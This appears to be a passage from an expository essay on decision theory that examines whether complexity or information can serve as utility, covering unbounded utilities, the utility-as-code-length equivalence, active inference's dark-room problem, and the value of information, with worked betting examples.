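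The decision theorist James Joyce, whom Lopez-Wild quotes, gives a well-known reply to such demands. He holds that expected utility is a standard for judging decisions and not a procedure for making them. An agent need not have the concept of utility, as long as her desires and beliefs, however she arrives at them, fit the theory. This is a good answer to the complaint that people don't consciously calculate utilities, but it doesn't help Clara, because no computable process, conscious or not, could produce all her choices. Joyce's distinction does protect the ethical claim, because a standard can be correct even if people can only approximate it. They may often be able to tell that a forest is more complex than a car park without computing the complexity of either.

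The forum post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* argues for a stronger claim, that perfect rationality requires solving uncomputable problems whatever the agent values. In its example, an agent can win a prize by correctly answering whether a given program ever halts. A perfectly rational agent would always choose the right answer, so it would solve the halting problem. The argument shows that K isn't the only source of uncomputable choices. But the agent in the post knows it wants the prize and doesn't know which answer wins it, whereas Clara can have two states fully described in front of her and still be unable to tell which she prefers.

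She could switch to a computable measure, such as the size of a compressed file, but that would change her preferences. An ordinary compression program finds no pattern in the digits of π, so she would rank them about equal to coin flips, although the two differ in Kolmogorov complexity by almost a million bits.

### Infinite expected complexity

K has no upper limit, and an unbounded utility function can give a lottery infinite expected utility. Suppose someone offers Clara a version of the St Petersburg game with bits in place of money. They toss a coin until it lands heads and, if that takes n tosses, they produce a record of 2ⁿ further tosses. The probability of stopping at n is 2⁻ⁿ and the record has a complexity of about 2ⁿ bits, so each possible value of n adds about one bit to the expected complexity. Since there are infinitely many possible values of n, the expected complexity is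 infinite.

Clara prefers this lottery, or even a one-in-a-billion chance of it, to every state, however complex. This violates the continuity axiom, which requires that if she prefers B to A, some mixture of A and the lottery is exactly as good to her as B. No mixture is, because any chance of the lottery makes the mixture infinitely good, and with no chance of it she just has A.

Clara might never meet anyone with such a coin and enough paper, but her own beliefs can cause the same problem. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, she uses the universal prior, which gives each string s the probability that a universal computer running on random bits would print it. This probability is roughly 2^(−K(s)), so the expected complexity is, up to constant factors, the sum of K(s)·2^(−K(s)) over all strings. Tadaki proved that this sum is infinite. If it were a finite number d, dividing each term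 by d would give a new assignment of probabilities that a program could approximate from below. For any such assignment, there is a constant c such that c times the universal prior is at least as large for every string. So K(s)·2^(−K(s))/d would never exceed c·2^(−K(s)), and K(s) would never exceed c·d, which is impossible because complexity has no upper limit.

A better-known theorem concerns unbounded utility in general. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considered an agent that acts, receives perceptions from an unknown environment, and acts again, without end. He assumed three things:

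- The agent's utility depends only on its sequence of perceptions.
- The utility is computably unbounded from above, which means that a program can look at the beginning of a sequence and certify that its utility exceeds some number, and that these certified numbers have no upper limit.
- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can compute a lower bound for each of these probabilities.

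Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined, because short programs can generate extremely large numbers. As the descriptions of environments get longer, the environments' probabilities shrink no faster than some computable rate, but the largest utilities repeatedly outgrow every computable rate. Infinitely many environments therefore each contribute at least one unit to the expected utility sum. If the utility is also computably unbounded from below, the sum is undefined, and the agent can't compare policies by expected utility.

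De Blanc's theorem doesn't cover K, because no program can certify arbitrarily high complexity. In his discussion he gives K as an example of an unbounded utility function with a finite expectation. Tadaki's expectation is infinite because he uses a different prior. De Blanc's example gives the program at place i in a list a weight of 2⁻ⁱ. The thousandth program is only about ten bits long, so its output has a complexity of about ten bits, but its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Weights that fall this steeply make the average finite. The universal prior gives a ten-bit program a weight of about one in a thousand, which makes the average infinite. The two results can be compared even though Tadaki's strings are finite and de Blanc's sequences are infinite, because an environment can send any finite string, then an end marker, then zeros forever. Whether Clara's expectations are finite therefore depends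 on how fast her probabilities fall.

*Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) proves that the corresponding sum is also infinite for time-bounded complexity, a computable version of K that counts only programs that finish within a set number of steps. This version is worse than K in one respect, because a program can certify that a message's complexity is high. If Clara's utility is the time-bounded complexity of a message she receives, de Blanc's theorem therefore applies to her even with the steep prior.

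De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function. Clara can get one by assuming that the universe can hold only a limited number of bits at a fixed resolution. That is reasonable as far as anyone knows, but it makes her coherence depend on physics. Or she can compress the scale, for instance by using K/(K + 1,000), which never reaches 1. States with complexities of 0, 1,000 and 3,000 bits then have utilities of 0, 1/2 and 3/4. A fair coin toss between 0 and 3,000 bits has an expected utility of 3/8, so she prefers a certain 1,000 bits. With plain K, the toss averages 1,500 bits, so she prefers the toss. Compression has therefore changed her attitude to gambles, and the theory of complexity gives no reason to choose 1,000 over any other constant. Her compressed utility could still rank states in the same order as complexity, but it is no longer identical to complexity,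 as the plain claim requires.

The infinities shouldn't count against complexity alone. A utilitarian who adds up happiness without limit faces them too, and the simplest form of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids them only by assuming finitely many outcomes.

### Swapping pleasure and pain

Take a full description of a happy world, written in English, and exchange the words "pleasure" and "pain" wherever they occur. Call the original x and the result x′. A short program can make the exchange. In Python it takes fewer than a hundred characters, or 800 bits. So any program that prints x becomes a program for x′ with the addition of about 800 bits, and because a second exchange restores the original, the reverse is also true:

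|K(x) − K(x′)| ≤ c, where c is about 800 bits

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the description or the number of people in the world. Most people would say that x and x′ differ enormously in utility. Clara may even prefer x′. If she prefers x, adding a slip of paper with 2,000 recorded coin flips to x′ will change her mind, because it raises the complexity of x′ by about 2,000 bits, which is more than enough to make up the difference.

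Logical depth is also nearly the same for x and x′, because exchanging the labels takes a single quick pass through the text. By Bennett's slow growth law, x′ therefore can't be much deeper than x, and the reverse holds because the same exchange turns x′ back into x. Measures of structure such as sophistication also barely distinguish the two descriptions, because they have the same pattern with two labels exchanged.

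A complete physical description would contain nerve cells rather than the word "pain", and turning suffering brains into happy ones might take a very long program. People in pain also behave differently, so a realistic miserable world would have a different history from the happy one and perhaps a quite different complexity. But the identity claim is meant to hold for all states, so one pair is enough to refute it, and some pairs don't require turning suffering brains into happy ones. Exchanging "Red" and "Blue" throughout the description of the cup final turns the winners into the losers and hardly changes the complexity, and Ana's and Ben's preferences between the two states don't depend on how many bits each takes. A defender could adopt a language in which the exchange takes a great many bits, but would need to know which world is the good one before designing it.

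Vidal and Delahaye can reply more easily, since they are saying what agents ought to value. They could argue that people in constant pain write fewer novels and build fewer observatories, so a miserable world would lose its organised complexity over time. This empirical claim is probably fair for many kinds of suffering, but it makes pleasure valuable as a means to complexity. It gives them no reason to prefer x to x′ when both worlds are equally complex and last equally long. They can either accept that two such worlds are equally good, which few people will believe, or count complexity as one of several goods, including the absence of suffering.

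## Can every utility function be rewritten as a code length?

Clara began with a measure of complexity and tried to use it as her utility. We can also begin with an agent's utilities and build a measure in bits that matches them. With finitely many states, this works whatever the agent wants, so we learn very little from it about whether complexity is worth having.

### From utilities to bits

A code assigns each state a string of bits, and an efficient code gives the shortest strings to the most common states. Morse code does this with letters, using one symbol for E and four for Q. The best code for a probability model P uses −log₂ P(x) bits for state x, which is the state's surprisal under that model. This number is rarely whole, but encoding many states together can bring the average length per state arbitrarily close to the average surprisal.

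On the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, showed how to turn a utility function into such a code. (The username belongs to John Wentworth.) The trick is to invent a model in which better states are more probable:

P(x) = 2^(u(x)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of 2^(u(x)) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose Ana's utilities for a league match are 2 for a Reds win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a Blues win. Then Z = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

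| Result | Ana's utility | P | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reds win | 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 bits |
| Draw | 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 bits |
| Blues win | 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 bits |

P isn't Ana's forecast. She may be quite sure that the Reds will lose, and the table would stay the same.

The code length of any result is log₂ 7 − u(x), so each extra unit of utility saves one bit. For a lottery L over the results, it follows that

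expected code length of L = log₂ Z − EU(L)

The lottery with the highest expected utility is therefore always the one with the shortest expected code. An even chance of a Reds win or a Blues win has an expected utility of 1 and an expected code length of 1.81 bits. A certain draw has the same expected utility and code length, so Ana is indifferent between the two lotteries by either measure.

Each bit count depends on the unit of utility and on which other results are possible, as well as on how much Ana likes the result. Doubling her utilities to 4, 2 and 0 leaves her preferences unchanged, but the three code lengths become 0.39, 2.39 and 4.39 bits. If we add a fourth result, an abandoned match that Ana likes as much as a Reds win, Z rises to 11 and a Reds win now takes 1.46 bits, though nothing about a Reds win has changed. A state's Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, doesn't depend on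 which other states were possible.

### Making the world resemble a model

The expected code length of a lottery splits into two parts:

expected code length of L = H(L) + D(L‖P)

H(L) is the entropy of the lottery. D(L‖P), the divergence of L from P, is the average number of bits wasted by using a code designed for P when the real probabilities are L. It is zero only if L and P are identical. johnswentworth interprets the split to mean that an agent who maximises expected utility is trying to make the world more predictable and make it look like the model P.

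If Ana could choose any lottery, she would choose a certain Reds win, the most probable state in P, over P itself. A certain Reds win has no entropy and a divergence of 0.81 bits, for a total of 0.81. Choosing P, with chances of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, would reduce the divergence to zero, but the entropy would be 1.38 bits, for a worse total of 1.38.

The interpretation works only when the agent can't change the entropy, which the post ensures by redescribing the choice. For example, an agent might settle a question by flipping a coin or rolling a die, which have different entropies. In the redescription, the coin and the die both always land, the state records both results, and the agent chooses only which of them counts. The entropy is then the same either way, so only the divergence is left to minimise. This is mathematically sound, but if the coin and die are fair and the model treats their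 extra records as uniformly random, the divergence is the old expected code length. The agent can't bring it to zero unless the model gave her favourite result a probability of 1. Otherwise, "making the world look like P" means getting as near as possible to a model that none of her options can match.

### Utilities with no upper limit

A code length can't be negative, but a utility function may have no highest value, as with the number of paperclips or the balance of pleasure over pain. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in the comments on the post. Another commenter, Sonata Green, gave the example of someone who wants as many pigeonholes as possible in a wall. Each extra hole has to shorten the code for the wall. If the bare wall takes 50 bits and the code uses whole bits, it can't get any shorter after fifty holes.

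Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips is bigger, so it takes more bits to describe before anybody has organised it, and there are more bits to save. johnswentworth gave a more technical reply, which was to cap the number of paperclips, work out the code, and then raise the cap. If utility equals the number of clips and the world can hold at most 99, a world with 3 clips takes about 97 bits and a world with 5 takes about 95. If the world can hold 999, they take about 997 and 995. As the cap rises, both lengths go to infinity, but the difference between them stays at two bits, so one can track only the differences.

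This preserves the preferences, but it is hard to see in what sense it preserves the code, since every state now needs infinitely many bits. Only the differences in utility remain, with a minus sign in front. The rewriting is only part of the problem, because under the conditions that de Blanc described, an agent with unbounded utility has no usable expected utilities to rewrite. The rewriting can also fail for a bounded utility function. If infinitely many states all have a utility of 1, Z is infinite and there is no model P. The rewriting works whenever Z is finite, which covers every case with finitely many states.

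### The same agent with the opposite code

Ana now appears to be an agent who wants the world to have a short description, and one might take this as evidence that rational agents favour simplicity. So put a minus sign in the exponent:

P′(x) = 2^(−u(x)) / Z′

For Ana's three results, the powers are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which add up to Z′ = 7/4. A Reds win gets a probability of 1/7 and a code length of 2.81 bits, a draw gets 2/7 and 1.81 bits, and a Blues win gets 4/7 and 0.81 bits. The code length is now u(x) + 0.81, so it rises with utility. Ana's preferences and beliefs haven't changed, but she is now maximising her expected code length.

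If Ben's utilities are 0, 1 and 2, then P′ is the model that the original recipe gives for him. Ana minimises bits in her own code and maximises them in Ben's. The two-part split changes as well. Ana makes the same choices throughout, but she seems to seek order and approach a model under P, and to seek noise and move away from a model under P′. The problem with infinities also moves to the other end of the scale, since Z′ is infinite if there is no limit to how bad states can be.

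So neither the equivalence nor its flipped version can show whether complexity is good or bad. As with the rigged machines of the previous section, somebody had to know Ana's preferences before writing either code. In the comments, Sonata Green asked what happens if the agent wants "greebles", meaning fiddly surface detail. In reply, johnswentworth suggested picking a code that gives smooth walls even longer strings than detailed ones. This is correct, and it means that someone who loves baroque churches and someone who loves bare concrete both minimise description length, each in a suitable code.

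To make a substantive claim, one would first fix the code, for example as the shortest program in some standard language, and then say that agents prefer states with short codes, or that they prefer states with long ones. Such a claim could be wrong about some agents, and it is wrong about at least one of Ana and Ben, for the reasons given in the discussion of the cup final.

The commenter localdeity doubted that the bits measure preference or anything else. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and an agent likes a random three quarters of them. Giving her what she wants narrows the possibilities from 100 bits to 99.58, however much she cares. In reply, johnswentworth welcomed this result, because such an agent is easy to satisfy and others could accommodate her while giving up little. On this view, the bits measure how much an agent is asking for.

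localdeity's next example was a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another in the left column and a third in the top row. Each wants a single arrangement out of about 17 trillion, or some 44 bits' worth of narrowing, but the top row takes far more lifting. The defence was that energy spent on lifting could have been spent elsewhere, so a description of the wider world should include it. localdeity answered that a charged battery has few possible internal arrangements and waste heat has a great many, so once one counts the energy, the number of bits still doesn't follow the cost. localdeity seems to have the better of this exchange. The bits record how selective a preference is under one way of counting states, which is useful to know but is neither the difficulty of satisfying it nor its strength.

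### Deriving rewards from probabilities

Ana's probabilities came from her utilities. In *A conversion between utility and information* (2009), Ortega and Braun went the other way. They had in mind systems with no explicit goal, whose behaviour an observer nevertheless wants to call purposeful. Some histories of such a system are more likely than others, and the observer can treat the likely ones as those the system "wants". They set three requirements on a reward function r:

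1. The reward of an event is a real number.
2. Rewards add up. The reward of a coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given that one has had the coffee.
3. One event has a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable.

Only one kind of function meets all three:

r(x) = k·log P(x), with k positive

Reward is therefore minus the surprisal, up to a choice of unit. To prove this, we write the reward as g(p), since the third requirement makes it depend only on the probability. The second requirement gives a run of n events, each with probability p given the earlier ones, a reward of n·g(p). The whole run has probability pⁿ, so g(pⁿ) = n·g(p). Two certain events in a row are still certain, so g(1) = 2g(1). Hence g(1) = 0, and anything less than certain has a negative reward.

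Three independent events of probability 1/10 all occur with probability 1/1000, which lies between the probabilities that nine (1/512) and ten (1/1024) independent events of probability 1/2 all occur. So 3g(1/10) lies between 9g(1/2) and 10g(1/2), and g(1/10) must be between 3 and 3.33 times g(1/2). Using more events narrows this range to a single value, log₂ 10, or about 3.32. The same argument works for any pair of probabilities, so g must be proportional to the logarithm of the probability.

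A second theorem in the paper contains the recipe that johnswentworth later arrived at, including the freedom to choose the unit. Ortega and Braun state it for any countable set of states whose desirabilities have an upper limit, which is slightly too broad. Their proof divides by Z without checking that it is finite, and the theorem fails when infinitely many states are equally good, because Z is then infinite.

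#### Is the probable desirable?

The first theorem depends almost entirely on the third requirement, which is false as a claim about what people want. A person who buys a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, so the requirement implies that losing is more desirable than winning. Rewards of this kind also violate Jeffrey's averaging rule, as Clara's surprisals did.

The third requirement also makes the second more demanding than it looks. In the coffee example, the croissant's reward is conditional on the coffee, which seems to leave room for things that go well together, but under the third requirement the coffee can change that reward only by changing the croissant's probability. Suppose a shop sends out left and right shoes independently, each with a probability of 1/2. Getting the left shoe doesn't change the probability of getting the right one, so the right shoe must be worth exactly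 as much with the left shoe as without it.

The requirement is more reasonable if the probabilities describe what an agent does. In *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010), Ortega and Braun distinguish propensities, which are the probabilities of a system's own outputs, from plausibilities, which are its expectations about inputs. In their reading of probability, which they call "teleological", one event is more probable than another because it is more desirable. For propensities, this resembles how economists infer preferences from choices. If Ben orders tea four mornings out of five, he probably likes tea better than coffee, though he might just order it out of habit. There is no similar argument for plausibilities, since a farmer can expect a drought without wanting one.

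Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function stays the same while the agent compares lotteries, and so does Ana's code. In the 2009 paper, by contrast, changing the probabilities changes the rewards, and the expected reward of a process is minus its entropy, averaged over time. The paper illustrates this with an agent that predicts the tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. As the agent learns, its losses from bad predictions fall towards zero, leaving only the coin's entropy, about 0.47 bits a toss. A coin that always landed heads would give the agent a higher expected reward, whether or not someone else won money on each head.

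Read literally, the theorem is nearly the opposite of the identity claim, since events that carry more information have lower reward. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), Ortega and Braun add a requirement for an adversary, who makes useful events less probable instead of more. For the adversary, k is negative and reward rises with information content. The sign depends on whether we assume that useful events are more probable or less probable, much as it did when we flipped Ana's exponent.

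### Paying for information with utility

The more useful part of the 2011 paper concerns agents who can't afford to find the best option. Perfect maximisers ignore the cost of deliberating, but somebody who spends years comparing savings accounts loses the interest in the meantime. Ortega and Braun measure that cost by how far the agent moves away from what she would have done by default. If p₀ gives the default probabilities of her choices and p the probabilities after deliberation, she should choose p to maximise

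Σ p(x)·U(x) − α·Σ p(x)·log₂(p(x)/p₀(x))

The first term is expected utility. The second is the divergence of p from p₀, in bits, multiplied by a factor α in units of utility per bit. They call the general quantity free utility, after free energy in physics, and they give a physical reason for including α. Compressing a gas particle into half the space gives one more bit of information about where it is, and this takes work. A decision-maker is also a physical system, so changing its probabilities must take work too.

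The solution makes each option's probability proportional to p₀(x)·2^(U(x)/α), where α is the penalty per bit of information. Suppose a saver has three accounts with utilities 2, 1 and 0, and would pick at random by default. With α = 1, her best probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the same as in Ana's model. They give her an expected utility of 1.43 minus a penalty of 0.21, for a score of 1.22. Picking at random has no penalty and scores 1. Always picking the best account gives a utility of 2 but a penalty of 1.58, so it scores only 0.42. She picks the best account 99.9% of the time when α = 0.1, but only 36% of the time, barely more than chance, when α = 10. As α approaches 0, she becomes an ordinary maximiser of expected utility.

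This is a reasonable model of limited reasoning, but it only makes sense if utility and information are different things. The accounts have their utilities before anyone computes any bits, and α sets how much utility is worth giving up per bit. If a state's utility were its information, the model would need no exchange rate between them.

An older line of work also treats information and utility as separate quantities. In 1968, Belis and Guiasu proposed a measure of information that multiplies each message's contribution to the entropy by a weight for its usefulness, giving −Σ w(x)·P(x)·log P(x). A fire alarm and a wrong number may be equally improbable, but the weights can reflect that only the alarm matters. *Disutility as a Probability* (1980) shows that one can express this measure in unweighted information theory by interpreting the utilities or disutilities as probabilities. This is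 less surprising than it sounds, because any list of positive numbers can be scaled to add up to 1 and treated as a probability distribution. The interpretation also doesn't explain where the utilities come from.

### Trading beliefs against desires

In Jeffrey's theory, people with different probabilities and desirabilities can have the same preferences. Suppose Ana thinks a Reds win and a Blues win are equally likely, and assigns them desirabilities of 1 and −1. Dora gives the Reds a 3/4 chance, and assigns desirabilities of 2/3 to a Reds win and −2 to a Blues win. "One of them wins" has a desirability of zero for both women, since for Dora 3/4 × 2/3 equals 1/4 × 2. They therefore rank every proposition about the match in the same order, and we can't tell from that ranking alone whether Dora is more optimistic than Ana about a Reds win or values it less.

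In general, each proposition has two numbers, its probability and its probability times its desirability. Both numbers add up when one joins propositions that can't be true together. One can therefore plot each proposition as an arrow with these numbers as coordinates, and rotate or shear all the arrows together without changing the preferences, as long as all the probabilities stay positive. The LessWrong post *probability is real and value is complex* explains this and calls it Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, after Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The ambiguity doesn't arise in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, because preferences over lotteries with known odds would separate Ana from Dora.

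Adele Lopez commented that the code-length post gave an intuitive explanation of this rotation. Another commenter, AlexMennen, pointed out that the rotation starts from an agent's beliefs and multiplies them by her utilities, whereas Ana's model P doesn't use her beliefs. This distinction is right, and neither construction involves a state's complexity.

### Preferring what one expects

Active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, represents an agent's preferences in its model of the world. The agent acts to reduce the surprisal of its sensations under that model. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), preferred sensations are more likely under the model, so the agent brings about what it prefers by reducing surprisal. For example, a person who "expects" to be warm is surprised by the cold and puts on a coat.

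The arithmetic is the same as Ana's. In the comments on the code-length post, mattmacdermott notes that the quantity Friston's agents minimise has one part for what they expect to learn and another identical to the expected code length. Friston often builds the preferred distribution by writing down a utility function and taking exponentials, as in the recipe above. The post itself suggests that Friston had probably said all this already.

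One objection to the idea that agents want to avoid surprise is that they would then find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated it, granting that the room would reduce surprise and adding, "There's more to life than that" (quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*).

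The standard reply is that surprise depends on whose model one uses. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an agent's sensations from their surprise under the agent's own model. Sensations in a dark room have low entropy. But evolution and experience have given people a model in which they eat, drink and move about, and under that model weeks in the dark would be extremely surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that they might not be surprising to a bat.

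The reply answers the objection, but it gives up the idea that agents want predictable surroundings, because they avoid departures from a model that already contains their preferences. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes how an artificial agent whose preferences instead consist only of its own confident predictions favours the actions from which it expects to learn least, which is the dark room problem again. The paper's remedy is to adjust a parameter so that the agent chooses actions that should improve its model.

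Some defenders have said instead that agents leave the room because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent whose model favours dark rooms would walk into one with the same "optimism". This objection seems correct, since "optimism" here only means that agents expect whatever their model favours.

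It is still unclear whether expecting and preferring are the same thing in this theory. If they are, the lottery ticket problem returns, and Ana can't believe that the Reds will probably lose while still wanting them to win. Such preferences also may not serve an agent well. *Active inference* (2019) reports simulations in which agents without preferences acquired them from experience, and it warns that these may conflict with the rewards the environment offers. By the theory's standard, such an agent succeeds if it keeps up a consistent pattern of behaviour, so a team used to losing could count as successful if it kept losing.

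The alternative is to use separate distributions for what the agent predicts and what it prefers. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) does this and compares the two by cross-entropy, the expected code length of the predicted states in a code designed for the preferred ones. Ana can then expect the Reds to lose without wanting them to. But her "surprise" at a defeat is 2.81 bits because she doesn't want it, and it would still be 2.81 bits after a season in which the Reds lost every match.

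## When are more information and more options worth more to an agent?

Complexity could still be useful to agents who don't value it for its own sake. A complex world usually contains more to find out and more to choose from than a simple one, and it seems plausible that both help people get whatever they want. Decision theory assigns values to information and options, so it provides a way to test both claims.

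### When one bit is worth more than a million

The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before acting. If s is a signal (anything the agent might observe) and a is an action, then

VoI = Σ P(s)·max_a EU(a | s) − max_a EU(a)

We calculate the value of a signal to an agent by first finding the expected utility of the best action given each result the signal might show. We then average these utilities over the possible results and subtract the expected utility of the best action without the signal.

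Suppose the two teams in the cup final are evenly matched, a draw is impossible, and a friend offers Ana an even bet of £1,000 on whichever team she likes. For simplicity, let her utility be the money she gains. Without more information, either bet has an expected gain of zero. If somebody reliable tells her the winner beforehand, she gains £1,000 for certain, so a message of one bit is worth £1,000. A record of a million coin flips in a distant laboratory would remove a million bits of uncertainty, but it would be worth nothing to her because none of her actions pays more or less depending on the flips.

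In a 1966 article reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), the engineer Ronald Howard pointed out that Claude Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities. If losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally improbable, news of either carries the same number of bits. Howard concluded that no theory that ignores consequences could describe how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker.

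His main example is a company bidding for a contract, which goes to the lowest bidder. The company's own cost is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from £0 to £2 million. With no further information, the best bid is £1.25 million, for an expected profit of about £281,000. Learning its own cost would add only about £10,000, while learning the lowest rival bid would add about £281,000, 27 times as much. Yet if both amounts are measured to the nearest £1,000, learning the cost provides about 10 bits of information and learning the rival bid about 11. The rival bid is worth more because knowing it lets the company decide whether to win the contract, whereas knowing its own cost only helps it avoid bad contracts and adjust its price.

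The values of pieces of information also don't add up as bits do. The two amounts are independent, so learning both removes uncertainty exactly equal to the sum of their entropies. But knowing both is worth about £302,000, more than the £292,000 total of their separate values, because the company can then never lose money.

### Can free information do harm?

The value of information is an average, and a particular message can leave someone worse off. In a follow-up article in the same collection, Howard worked out how often this happens to the company. Learning its cost leaves its profit unchanged with probability 19/32 and lowers it with probability 7/32.

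Pettigrew (2024) gives a simpler case in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Sunny, windy and rainy weather are equally likely. Staying in has a utility of 8, while going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, for an average of 7. An agent who knows only this will stay in. If she learns that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10, so she goes. If it turns out to be windy, she gets 6 instead of 8 because she learned something true. Finding out whether it is raining is still worth 1⅓ units in advance, since there is a two-thirds chance that her expected utility rises from 8 to 10 and a one-third chance that it stays at 8.

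The Value of Information Theorem, which the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson proved in 1931, generalises this. Free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, and raises it if the evidence has some chance of making her original choice look worse than another. Whatever she learns, she can still make her original choice. She switches only if another option looks better on her updated beliefs, so her expected utility, averaged over everything she might learn, can't go down.

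Pettigrew describes what happens when some of the theorem's conditions fail. One condition is that the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap. Suppose an agent looks at a clock whose hand is equally likely to be at any of four positions, and she can read it only to within one position. If the hand points to 1, she learns that it points to 4, 1 or 2, so she thinks an even number is twice as likely as an odd one. Wherever the hand is, her evidence makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" more likely. If someone offers her bets on either answer that win 4 or lose 6, she'll take a losing bet every time, though she would have refused both without looking. She could avoid this by noticing that only position 1 produces that evidence, so the harm depends on her not knowing exactly what she has learned. The theorem also fails in Jeffrey's theory, which judges an action partly by what it indicates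 about the world.

More information can also make an agent worse off because of how other people react to it, and this problem matters more in practice. Suppose hail will destroy one of two farmers' crops, and they are about to agree to share the loss. If a forecast tells both of them whose field it will hit, the lucky one will refuse to sign. If both preferred the agreement to the gamble, both would have paid to stop the forecast. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proves that in almost every game, some small change gives a player more information and makes her worse off, unless one restricts in advance which changes to consider.

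### Comparing signals for every decision at once

How much a signal is worth depends on the decision, but one signal can be worth at least as much as another to every decision-maker, whatever the decision. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that this happens exactly when the second signal is a garbled version of the first (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2011, *Entropy and the value of information for investors*). Garbling a signal means adding random noise to it without looking at the state again.

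Suppose a scout predicts the winner of the final correctly 90% of the time. Ana's brother passes on the scout's predictions over a bad telephone line and reverses one in four of them, so he is right 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). For the even bet of £1,000, the scout's tip is worth £800 and the brother's £400. For a bet that risks £10,000 to win £1,000, Ana would need to be about 91% sure, so neither tip is worth anything. The brother's tip can't be worth more than the scout's for any decision, because someone who has the scout's tip could reverse it at random herself and act on the result. The converse, which is the harder half of the theorem, is that a signal that isn't a garbled version of another is worth more than the other for some decision.

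Most pairs of signals aren't related in this way. We can retell an example from Cabrales and colleagues as a race between three equally fast horses, Ash, Birch and Cedar. The Cedar tip reveals whether Cedar will win. The Ash tip is a text message that always arrives if Ash will win, arrives one time in ten if Birch will, and never arrives if Cedar will. A sponsor pays £30 for correctly answering either "Will Ash win?" or "Will Cedar win?".

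| Signal | Fall in entropy | Value for the Ash question | Value for the Cedar question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar tip | 0.92 bits | £0 | £10 |
| Ash tip | 0.79 bits | £9 | £1 |

Without a tip, the best answer to the Ash question is "no", which wins £20 on average. The Cedar tip doesn't improve on this, because even if it rules out Cedar, Ash and Birch are equally likely and "no" is still as good as "yes". With the Ash tip, one can answer "yes" if the text arrives and "no" if it doesn't, which is wrong only one time in thirty.

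Garbling a signal can't increase the amount of entropy it removes, so entropy doesn't reverse any ranking that Blackwell's theorem gives. But entropy also ranks pairs of signals that the theorem leaves unranked, and in those pairs the signal that removes more entropy can be worth less, as with the Ash question.

### When value does follow bits

In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, described a gambler whose gains exactly match her information. Suppose Ana's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so that every doubling is worth the same to her. A bookmaker offers even odds on each team, and she may divide all her money between them however she likes. Her best strategy is to divide it in proportion to her beliefs. With the scout's tip, she puts 90% of her money on the team he names and 10% on the other. Her wealth is then multiplied by 1.8 if he is right and by 0.2 if he is wrong,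 and the average gain in log₂ wealth is

0.9·log₂ 1.8 + 0.1·log₂ 0.2 = 0.53

The scout's tip also reduces the entropy of the result by 0.53 bits, from 1 to 0.47. The brother's tip removes 0.12 bits and adds 0.12 to Ana's average log wealth. Over ten matches, her money grows about fortyfold if she bets on the scout's tips and he is right nine times, and about 2.3-fold if she relies on her brother and he is right seven times.

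A gambler who wants only to maximise her average wealth would instead stake everything on whichever team the tip favours, and gain 80% on average from the scout's tip and 40% from the brother's. The scout's tip is worth twice as much to her, although it carries about 4.5 times as many bits. Value matches bits in Kelly's case because Ana has logarithmic utility, the odds match what she believed before the tip, and she can bet any share of her wealth on every result the tip concerns.

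The logarithm can also be part of the payment, as in some prediction markets, which pay forecasters a constant b times the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* shows that a forecaster's expected earnings then rise in proportion to the information she has, so b is the price of a bit. This proportionality holds for anyone who simply wants money, but only because whoever set up the market chose a logarithmic payment.

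#### From one gambler to a market of investors

Cabrales and colleagues tried to extend the link to many kinds of investor. Their investors satisfy these conditions:

- They are ruin-averse, meaning that no possible gain would persuade them to accept any chance of losing everything.
- Their aversion to risking a given share of their wealth doesn't fall as they get richer.
- None of the investments open to them has a positive expected return on their prior beliefs, so they invest only if they learn something.
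- They all start with the same prior beliefs.

Cabrales and colleagues study a class of investors and say that one signal dominates another if, whenever all these investors would refuse the first at some price, they would all refuse the second at that price too. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the first signal removes at least as much entropy as the second. The proof relies on the investor with logarithmic utility and access to every permitted investment. Of all the investors in the class, she will pay the most for any signal, and she values signals by the entropy they remove, as Kelly's gambler does.

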